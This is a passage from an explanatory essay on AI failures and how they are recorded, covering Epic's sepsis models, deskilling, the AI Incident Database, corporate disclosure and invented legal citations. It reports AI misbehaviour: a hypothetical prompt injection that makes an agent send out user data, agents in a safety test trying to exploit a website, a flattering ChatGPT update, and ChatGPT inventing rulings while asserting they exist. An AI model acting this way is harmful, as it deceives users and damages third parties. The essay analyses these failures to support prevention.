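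The inflated expectations that MITRE describes probably helped to sell the model, but hospitals also had more ordinary reasons to adopt it. Epic supplied the accuracy figures in internal documents that outside experts had not reviewed. The model was already part of software the hospitals owned, so it was much easier to adopt than a rival's product. The federal government judged hospitals on how they handled sepsis, which pressured them to show they were doing something about it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, an investigation by the health news site STAT found that Epic gave financial incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms.

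Loose federal rules did little to slow adoption, and hospitals commonly used such models without testing them on their own patients. Use by hundreds of hospitals is no evidence that a model is accurate if none of them has tested it. Still, an administrator could reasonably assume that Epic had checked the model and that those other hospitals would have noticed if it did not work. The engineers who approved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge because of its designer's reputation made a similar mistake.

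Habib (2021), an editorial published with the Michigan study, called for external validation before hospitals use such models widely. It recommended that health systems employ data scientists who can do the testing. That is reasonable for a large university hospital, but a small hospital may not be able to afford to hire them.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that the company now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. An Epic spokesperson, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed the first model. That may be true, but Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, before Epic released the model to hospitals.

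These changes address the main criticisms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. The researchers set each system's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. Between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

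The 60% detection rate excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model has no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it caught about 42% of all cases.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts tested the new model before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on local data and then ran it during 198,494 patient encounters with its scores hidden from clinicians. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. The number of patients counted as having sepsis also varied by definition, from 2,366 to 5,832, so any dispute over whether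 such a model works is partly about how to define sepsis.

Measured performance also depends on how the predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new model at three hospitals without local training. The study first judged the model once per patient, as most studies do. For patients who developed sepsis, this method uses only the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. It then judged the scores hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

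Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one so that staff are interrupted less often. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm muted a later, correct alert. Local training would probably improve all these results. Still, the results suggest that a hospital should test the alerts as its staff will receive them, including any muting.

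None of these three studies measured whether the new model saves lives. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using the new model for real-time prediction. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

Another sepsis model available in Epic's software, this one for children, has since had similar problems. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports on a 2026 study of 166,943 emergency visits in New York, 189 of which involved sepsis. The model caught 36% of these cases, and only 3% of its alerts were correct. When it gave no alert, it was right 99% of the time, but sepsis was so rare that never giving an alert would have been right 99.9% of the time.

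Epic replied that the study and the model used different criteria for sepsis. It added that children with sepsis at an Atlanta hospital group had received fluids significantly faster after the group adopted the model. The study's findings and the Atlanta result may both be true, since a model can speed up treatment for the children it catches while missing most of the others. The researchers worried that staff would assume a child was safe if there was no alert.

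### Losing a skill to a tool that works

A tool that works well can cause a different kind of over-reliance from the automation complacency discussed in the Uber case. Doctors who use AI every day may become worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the AI helps spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, more than 1,400 in total. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

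That is a large drop in a short time, but the evidence for it is limited. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be fairly small. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for those months, and something else may have changed at the centres. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different study, describes a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software over time.

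Even if deskilling is real, hospitals shouldn't necessarily remove the AI. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* notes that numerous trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas while using it. The loss of skill matters when the system breaks down or a doctor moves to a clinic that doesn't have it. A hospital could guard against this by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking how many adenomas they find.

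### The cost of refusing a good tool

The sepsis model missed 1,709 patients at Michigan, but about 60% of them still got antibiotics in time. A list of these failures would not show how the patients would have fared without the model. To find out whether a tool does more good than harm, researchers have to compare similar patients treated with and without it, ideally by assigning them at random.

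In 2019, Yasir Tarabichi and his colleagues tested Epic's original model in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. Doctors and a pharmacist received the alerts for about half of the 598 patients. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours in the other. The patients with alerts also spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The study covered only one hospital, and the pharmacist may explain some of the improvement. Even so, a model that looked nearly worthless at Michigan seems to have helped patients in Cleveland, where staff had a clear plan for acting on its alerts.

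Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts which patients are about to get worse, may be another example. Its average AUROC in outside tests was a modest 0.79. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a New Jersey hospital group sent the index's alerts straight to emergency teams, and that a study linked this to an 18% reduction in mortality.

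Bad publicity about one tool can also make people reject others. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, a critical care physician complains that journalists and health workers now assume sepsis warning systems won't work. Yet in May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a rival system from Johns Hopkins University. According to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026), Johns Hopkins says the system has cut deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. Its developers stand to gain from that figure. But if the figure is right, a hospital with 100 sepsis deaths a year that rejected the system because of Epic's record could miss the chance to prevent nearly 20 of them.

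The best evidence that medical AI can help comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading or AI-supported reading. The AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

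Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that AI did not cause screening to miss more cancers, but it does not show that AI prevented any deaths. A screening programme that rejected this system because of what happened with Epic's sepsis model would find about seven fewer of every 100 cancers at screening, and its radiologists would have far more scans to read.

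## The AI Incident Database: a shared record of failures

The Michigan researchers could test Epic's sepsis model because they had thousands of patients' records, but people who want to learn from another organisation's AI failure usually have only the news coverage. In late 2018 Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on what became the AI Incident Database, which collects that coverage. McGregor recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that aviation and nuclear power studied their failures systematically, while companies that built AI kept repeating the same mistakes.

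Yampolskiy and others already kept lists of AI failures, but anyone with a particular product in mind had to page through links. McGregor wanted something closer to the searchable archive of American air accidents. He also borrowed from computer security the practice of numbering publicly known software flaws, so that people know they are discussing the same one. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies fund, sponsored the first version of the database. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor helped found, now runs it.

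### From news story to numbered incident

McGregor's original definition of an AI incident, in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, covers near misses as well as actual harm. The editors' current definition also covers alleged harm, so they can add a case before a court rules on it. They can add a near miss only if somebody makes it public, so United's near miss outside Dulles would not have qualified before the crash.

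The definition also covers tools that did what their users wanted. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* describes an analysis of 346 incidents from 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes, meaning synthetic voices, videos or images of real people. In one, a woman in Florida lost $15,000 to scammers who had imitated her daughter's voice. Because the voice software worked as the scammers intended, its developers would learn little about errors from studying the incident, though a bank might learn a lot about when to question a payment.

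According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, research assistant Sam Yoon collected the first reports, starting from links that Yampolskiy and another researcher, Catherine Olsson, had gathered. Yoon used the links to choose search terms, then read the promising results on the first three pages of Google. Today anyone can submit a link to a public report through an online form, and a leaderboard credits the most active contributors.

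An editor then decides whether a submission describes a new event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One headline said that 24 workers had gone to hospital and another that 54 workers had needed treatment. The editors filed both stories under one incident number, though a reader could easily take them for two accidents. The paper uses a dataset of 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, an average of about 4.7 reports per incident. Editors match reports by hand, with help from software that suggests similar incidents.

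Keeping several reports together also preserves disagreements. The entry on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes began with 18 reports, because people dispute how much of the blame belongs to the technology and how much to humans.

McGregor expected the same disagreement over how to classify incidents, so he let outside groups add their own schemes. One, from Georgetown University, sorts incidents by the harm they caused. Another records what the system was for, how it worked and what technical fault caused the failure, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". Nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database by hand. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* instead uses language models to rate the severity of 13 kinds of harm in every incident, from negligible to catastrophic. Its developers say the models' ratings match experts' ratings about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other.

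### A face on the side of a bus

McGregor gives Incident 36 as one example of how an engineer might use the database. A system in China that publicly shames jaywalkers accused a woman who had not crossed any road, because its camera had picked up her picture on the side of a bus. The database includes news reports of the mistake, which an engineer working on image recognition for a self-driving car could find.

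Like a system that fines jaywalkers, the engineer's car has to tell people from pictures of people. She could therefore add a test in which a bus carrying a life-sized photograph of a pedestrian drives past. The car should not brake for the photograph, but it should still brake for a real person standing in front of the bus. The test needs both cases because an engineer in a hurry might fix the first problem by making the software ignore any human figure that overlaps a bus. A news story is enough for this purpose because it describes the failure mode, and she can study the mechanism in her own software.

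In another of McGregor's examples, a social network plans to translate users' posts automatically. Its risk officer searches the database for "translate" and finds a man who was arrested because his "good morning" was translated as "attack them". The company cannot prevent every mistranslation, but it can label the text as a machine translation so that readers, including police officers, know to doubt it.

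Both examples are hypothetical. McGregor names no carmaker that added the bus test and no network that added the label after reading an entry.

### What the counts leave out

In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database home page was number 1,828. The editors had added 148 incident numbers between May and July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The 2025 total is higher than Voice&Data's 346, probably because editors keep adding older incidents.

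Other collections are much larger. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to group news articles. In early December 2026, it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases, including these two, and screened out the OECD reports in which no harm had occurred, leaving 9,001 incidents since 2016.

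None of these totals says how dangerous AI is. The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × chance that a harm gets recorded

Recorded incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but we don't know how much AI use grew, how often it caused harm, or what share of harms journalists reported. Assuming that share stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22% if AI use doubled, but rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%.

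Comparisons between products have the same problem. ChatGPT appeared in 35 of the 2025 incidents, while Grok, Claude and Gemini appeared in 11 each. Suppose that a chatbot with 35 incidents had 10 billion conversations that year, and a rival with 11 incidents had 1 billion. The first has 3.5 recorded incidents per billion conversations and the second has 11, so the rival looks about three times as risky despite having about a third as many incidents. If journalists are also four times as likely to report a harm when it involves the first chatbot, because it is more famous, the rival is more than 12 times as risky. Waymo can publish a crash rate because it knows how many miles its cars have driven, but the database has no equivalent figure for these products.

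The OECD notes that media coverage of AI incidents has increased recently but has fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share is mildly reassuring, though a large increase in articles about AI investment would also lower it.

Press coverage also misses whole types of failure, such as the sepsis cases that Epic's model failed to flag at Michigan, which no reporter could have noticed individually. Many entries about one failure mode are a good reason to investigate it, but having only a few is very weak evidence of safety.

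### From collecting to analysing

News stories often show what went wrong but seldom why. This matters especially for AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions by themselves to complete a task. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted the methods that accident investigators use for human error. They look for causes in three places:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, its training method, its standing instructions and the software that connects it to its tools.
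- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear request, more access than the task needs, or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are the agent's mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction on a web page that tells any AI agent reading it to send out its user's private data, and an agent obeys. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The system factor might be weak filtering of what the agent reads, and the contextual factor is the page. The cognitive error is treating text on a page as an order from the user. With these causes separated, the developer can improve the filter and the user's employer can block the page.

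To find out which explanation is right, investigators need logs of what the agent did, details of its design and tools, and preferably its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Public databases usually contain none of this. In Incident 1,828, for example, AI agents in a safety test by the company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI's published account left out the names of the models because Epoch had not independently verified which ones Trajectory had used.

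Even a developer with full access to a system may struggle to find the cause of a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models flatter users excessively. The company later suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to cause the problem.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, had better material than news stories. They collected 150 incidents from systems that combine several parts, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that writes answers from them. Of these, 97 came from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies that supplied anonymised reports. Every incident had a documented root cause. Paul and Nandy sorted them into 23 failure modes, in five groups according to where the failure began:

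| Where the failure began | Incidents | One of the failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | The search index goes out of date |
| Generation | 31 | The model invents answers from irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holds up the whole system |
| Orchestration | 28 | The software retries a failed step endlessly |
| Integration | 24 | Two parts expect data in different formats |

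In 51% of the incidents, the system kept running and passed its automatic checks while producing bad results. People took an average of 4.2 days to notice these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Newspapers would report few silent failures. In one case, a routine job at a company changed the software that indexed documents but not the software that interpreted users' questions. The search tool began returning irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

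Paul and Nandy then tested safeguards by deliberately introducing each of the 23 faults into a six-part system, 100 times with each safeguard and 100 times without. Checking output quality between parts caught 73% of the silent failures. The figures may not carry over to larger systems, and the company incidents came from only a few organisations. Paul and Nandy also blame one incident on a rounding error that turned 0.85 into 0.85000000000000001, which cannot be quite right because computers ordinarily store those as the same number. Still, the study traces failures to their mechanisms and tests remedies, which nobody could do with press reports alone.

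*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes what prevents this kind of analysis on a larger scale. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. There is no agreement on whether a recurring failure, or one model harming people in many places, counts as one incident or hundreds. Some organisations design their reporting forms to collect enough detail to find a cause, while others collect only enough to show that somebody should investigate.

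Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for spotting near misses in AI. Automatic monitoring would not be enough, since people reported 38.3% of the incidents in one study of cloud services for generative AI. Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting form, but warn that collecting incident reports does not reduce risk by itself.

### Why companies do not share

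McGregor hoped that companies and governments would collect and share incidents themselves, rather than leave most of the work to volunteers working from news links. In June 2026 he wrote that this had not happened as he had hoped.

He blames legal liability. An injured person has to establish a harm to win damages, and an incident report describes one in writing. A report that also explains honestly what caused the harm is even more useful to that person's lawyers, who can demand internal documents during a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar cases waiting on the result. The companies that understand their failures best therefore have the most reason not to write them down. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

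This explanation is plausible, though McGregor has no data to separate fear of lawsuits from fear of bad publicity or of helping competitors. Airlines also get sued, but NASA keeps no record of who filed a near-miss report, and a pilot's mistake on an approach could have happened at any airline. Readers could often tell whose chatbot a report described even if the company's name were removed.

Governments already collect reports of software security flaws, and companies mostly accept this because it protects them too. Collecting reports of harms is much harder politically because it would help people sue powerful companies. McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents and expand later. A bill then before Congress, H.R. 9333, could lead to federal reporting.

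He advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That is realistic, and it would probably make each company's own products safer. But other companies would not learn about the incidents, much as United's warning in 1974 reached only its own crews.

Careful companies have a reason to want more openness. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports McGregor's argument that, without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. But the first company to share takes on the legal risk alone.

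### What companies tell their investors

American law requires listed companies to report their important risks to investors, and companies can face legal liability for misleading statements. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether AI incidents appear in these reports. Of the 1,597 incidents in the database on 27 July 2026, they matched 307 to 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of the matched incidents. They then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed in the 12 months after each incident.

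| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

At most seven of the 307 incidents were therefore traceable in the filings. The general language was often only loosely relevant, covering both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. To check whether their keyword searches had missed anything, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no mention of them. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 40 checks is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%, which would not change the result much.

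Most of the incidents that companies did disclose had affected their financial accounts or led to formal legal action. The reported impacts included about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors from Cruise. Severity seemed to matter less, as companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents, but seven disclosures are too few to be sure.

None of this shows that a company broke the law. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident can ruin someone's life without affecting Alphabet's profits. The sample also includes only publicized incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla could trace to a listed company. They excluded 243 involving private companies.

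Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed the general type of risk involved in 1,901 incidents, either before or after they happened. In half of the cases, the companies had done neither. Companies' filings covered the risk type in 67% of cases where a system broke down, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of those that harmed society more widely, for example by damaging the news media. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of risk that Alphabet had warned of in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet did not mention that type of harm in its filings before or afterwards. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

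### Has the database prevented a repeat?

There is little evidence that the AI Incident Database has prevented larger mistakes. McGregor's review of eight years of the project lists real achievements: the OECD built its reporting framework partly on the project's work, newspapers have used its analysis, and researchers have studied its entries. He says the database has enabled thousands of people to build better and safer systems, but he does not name a failure that anyone avoided because of an entry.

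Prevented failures are hard to find because journalists do not report accidents that did not happen. Aviation's near-miss system has the same difficulty, but NASA can at least point to hazards that people fixed after an alert. Each alert goes to a person who can act on it, whereas an entry in the AI Incident Database helps only if the right developer looks for it or happens to see it.

The database contains many repeat incidents. In November 2026 the editors added a fake video of a Slovenian surgeon promoting a parasite remedy, and the country's medical chamber said that scammers had misused his identity before. Such cases don't prove that the database is useless, because scammers are unlikely to consult it to prevent harm.

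Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that publicity can change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an audit that published the error rates of commercial AI systems, and the providers then narrowed the gaps it had exposed. In both cases the public could see how a named company had performed by a consistent measure. A collection of news stories puts less pressure on a company, which can attribute a higher number of incidents to having more users.

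*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, August 2026) proposed linking past incidents to current uses of AI where people can still act on the risk. This would help warnings reach the people who need them. It would also make the database's effect easier to test, because researchers could record which organisations received a warning, what they changed, and whether the same failure happened there less often than at organisations that received none.

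## Invented court citations: a well-known failure that keeps recurring

When a lawyer asks a chatbot for past rulings that support an argument, the chatbot can produce rulings that do not exist. Researchers call this kind of plausible but false output hallucination. Newspapers, judges and bar associations have been warning lawyers about this failure since 2023, so if publicity can stop people from repeating a failure, it should have stopped this one.

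### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca. According to the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023), he said a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca answered that he had missed the two-year deadline in an international treaty. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline, but his firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT to make the argument, then to supply cases supporting it, and then to supply more.

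These prompts asked for support for a conclusion he had already chosen. At a later hearing, the judge asked why he had cited cases without reading them. He replied, "I thought Chat GPT was a search engine," according to Inner City Press (2023).

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. Midpage's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* gives the dates that followed. Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March that they could not find several of the cases. The judge could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The lawyers had checked the cases by asking ChatGPT, whose output stated that they "indeed exist" and were in the standard legal databases, according to *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* on Kris Yotam's wiki. On 25 April LoDuca filed excerpts from the supposed rulings, which ChatGPT had also written.

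On 25 May, Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000 in total, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented ruling. Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT* notes that he would not have punished them if they had admitted the problem immediately.

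The rule Castel applied limits a penalty to what is enough to deter the same lawyers and others like them. He counted the publicity as a reason not to impose a harsher penalty, so he was relying on it for part of the deterrence. The programmer Simon Willison also expected the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers", an expectation he later called naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

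### What happened next

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, since 2023. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It also includes false quotations and real cases cited for points they do not support. Some entries record only a warning rather than a punishment.

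The American totals below come from two analyses of the database, done on different dates. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted all cases, while Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted only those involving lawyers.

| Year | All US cases, to 27 July 2026 | US cases involving lawyers, to 12 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
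| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

Most of the other American cases involve people representing themselves, who account for 885 entries, compared with 587 for lawyers. In June 2026 the database had 1,600 cases from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The United States had 1,116, Canada 173, Australia 74 and Britain 59. By October the total had risen to 2,203.

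Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. Most American law firms are small, so this doesn't show that small firms are more careless. Large firms have submitted such filings too. The Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026). Even judges have issued orders with invented citations. In October 2026 an appeals court took a Mississippi judge off a case after a law clerk used AI to draft an order that cited a nonexistent ruling and statements from fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

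Like the incident counts in the previous section, the database has no denominator, so the rise could reflect more use of AI, more errors per use or closer checking. Use has certainly grown. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that people representing themselves have roughly doubled their share of federal filings since ChatGPT appeared. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) questions whether better detection explains the growth, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a good argument that Charlotin didn't simply get better at searching. But judges and opposing lawyers may now check citations they would once have trusted, and that would add few older cases because few of them will recheck old briefs.

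The count is also too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts miss many invented citations and do not mention others in their decisions. Most American rulings come from state trial courts, whose decisions rarely appear in the databases that Charlotin can search.

The number of cases may be falling, but it is too early to say that the problem has peaked. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. But Charlotin's database grew from 1,455 entries on 17 May to 2,184 on 10 October, or about five a day, which is close to its pace the previous December. Some of the additions are older decisions, and the counts for recent quarters will be too low until Charlotin finds the rest of their cases.

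Publicity did not stop the failure from recurring, but it may have made it less frequent. Nobody knows how many lawyers read about Mata and began checking their citations, because those lawyers would not appear in the database.

### Why lawyers keep doing it

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected the explanations lawyers gave to courts. A lawyer facing a fine has good reason to plead ignorance, so the explanations are not neutral evidence, but they help separate several possible causes.

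Some lawyers said they did not know that chatbots often invent sources. One of them, a California lawyer whom a court fined $10,000, had used four different chatbots. Not knowing was more believable in 2023 than in 2025, when courts had already issued hundreds of public rulings on invented citations.

Other lawyers knew about the problem with chatbots but thought their own tool was different. A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations in a Westlaw product without realising that it used AI. A lawyer in Washington, DC, had never had a problem with the AI assistant from Lexis, another legal database company, so he ignored its warning to double-check, which looks like automation complacency. The companies encouraged this confidence. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin found that most of the main vendors had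 overstated how well their products avoid hallucination.

Time is a third explanation. An Indiana lawyer blamed a three-day deadline. The fines are also small compared with the time that lawyers save. Suppose that checking a brief takes three hours, worth $900, and that skipping the check carries a 5% chance of a $3,000 fine, which is the median in Vaquill's count of American lawyers:

0.05 × $3,000 = $150

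On those invented odds, the total cost of getting caught would have to reach $18,000 for checking to save money. A damaged reputation or a suspended licence might cost that much, and the largest American penalty for a lawyer was about $110,000. But only 158 of the 587 entries for lawyers record a payment of more than $1. Langham describes growing severity, yet in her figures the share of American cases with fines fell from 19% in 2025 to 9% in 2026. Some of the 2026 cases may still end in fines.

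The most common excuse was that an assistant, a clerk or a hired writer had used the AI. If that is true, a warning to the lawyer who signs the brief may never reach the person using the AI. It also means the lawyer filed the brief without opening the cases it cites, a bad habit that long predates chatbots.

The lawyer in a Louisiana case from May 2026 knew that his first draft contained invented quotations because a clerk had found them. He asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

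### Do warnings and experience help?

Experiments suggest that the Louisiana lawyer's behaviour is common. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI was told to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers warned all the students that the AI might be wrong and told them to think critically.

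When the students saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whether to trust the assistant. In the study's summary figures, they accepted the advice of a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without the correct answers, they accepted the right assistant's advice 38% of the time and the wrong one's 48% of the time, so they did not learn to trust the right one more. Even with feedback, 61% of students in the first experiment adopted the answer of an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row, when the last question was one they had felt unsure about.

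A lawyer who does not look up a citation is like the students who got no feedback. If nobody notices that a case is invented, the work seems to have succeeded, and a judge may not complain until months later.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to false AI output. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice as readily as those who did not. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. This supports studying failure modes, though the evidence is still limited.

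The review also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave its sources. This helps little in court, where the error is the invented source itself. Although a citation makes an answer easier to check, it also makes the answer look as if someone has already checked it.

Incentives seem to matter too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with access to it answered more questions but got only 27.5% right, compared with 75.9% for people without it. Participants paid for accuracy relied on the AI less and overruled it more often. Fines might therefore work if they were likely and prompt, but currently they are not.

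### Will better models make this obsolete?

Many people have argued that the problem is temporary, because newer models will stop inventing cases. If they are right, studying the errors of models that companies will soon replace would be of little use.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested this on eight generations of ChatGPT's free version. They gave each one the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the resulting citations, more than 8,000 in all. Here are three of the models beside the American cases for the same year:

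| Free ChatGPT model | Invented citations | US cases that year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | about 25% | 11 |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 37 |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 524 |

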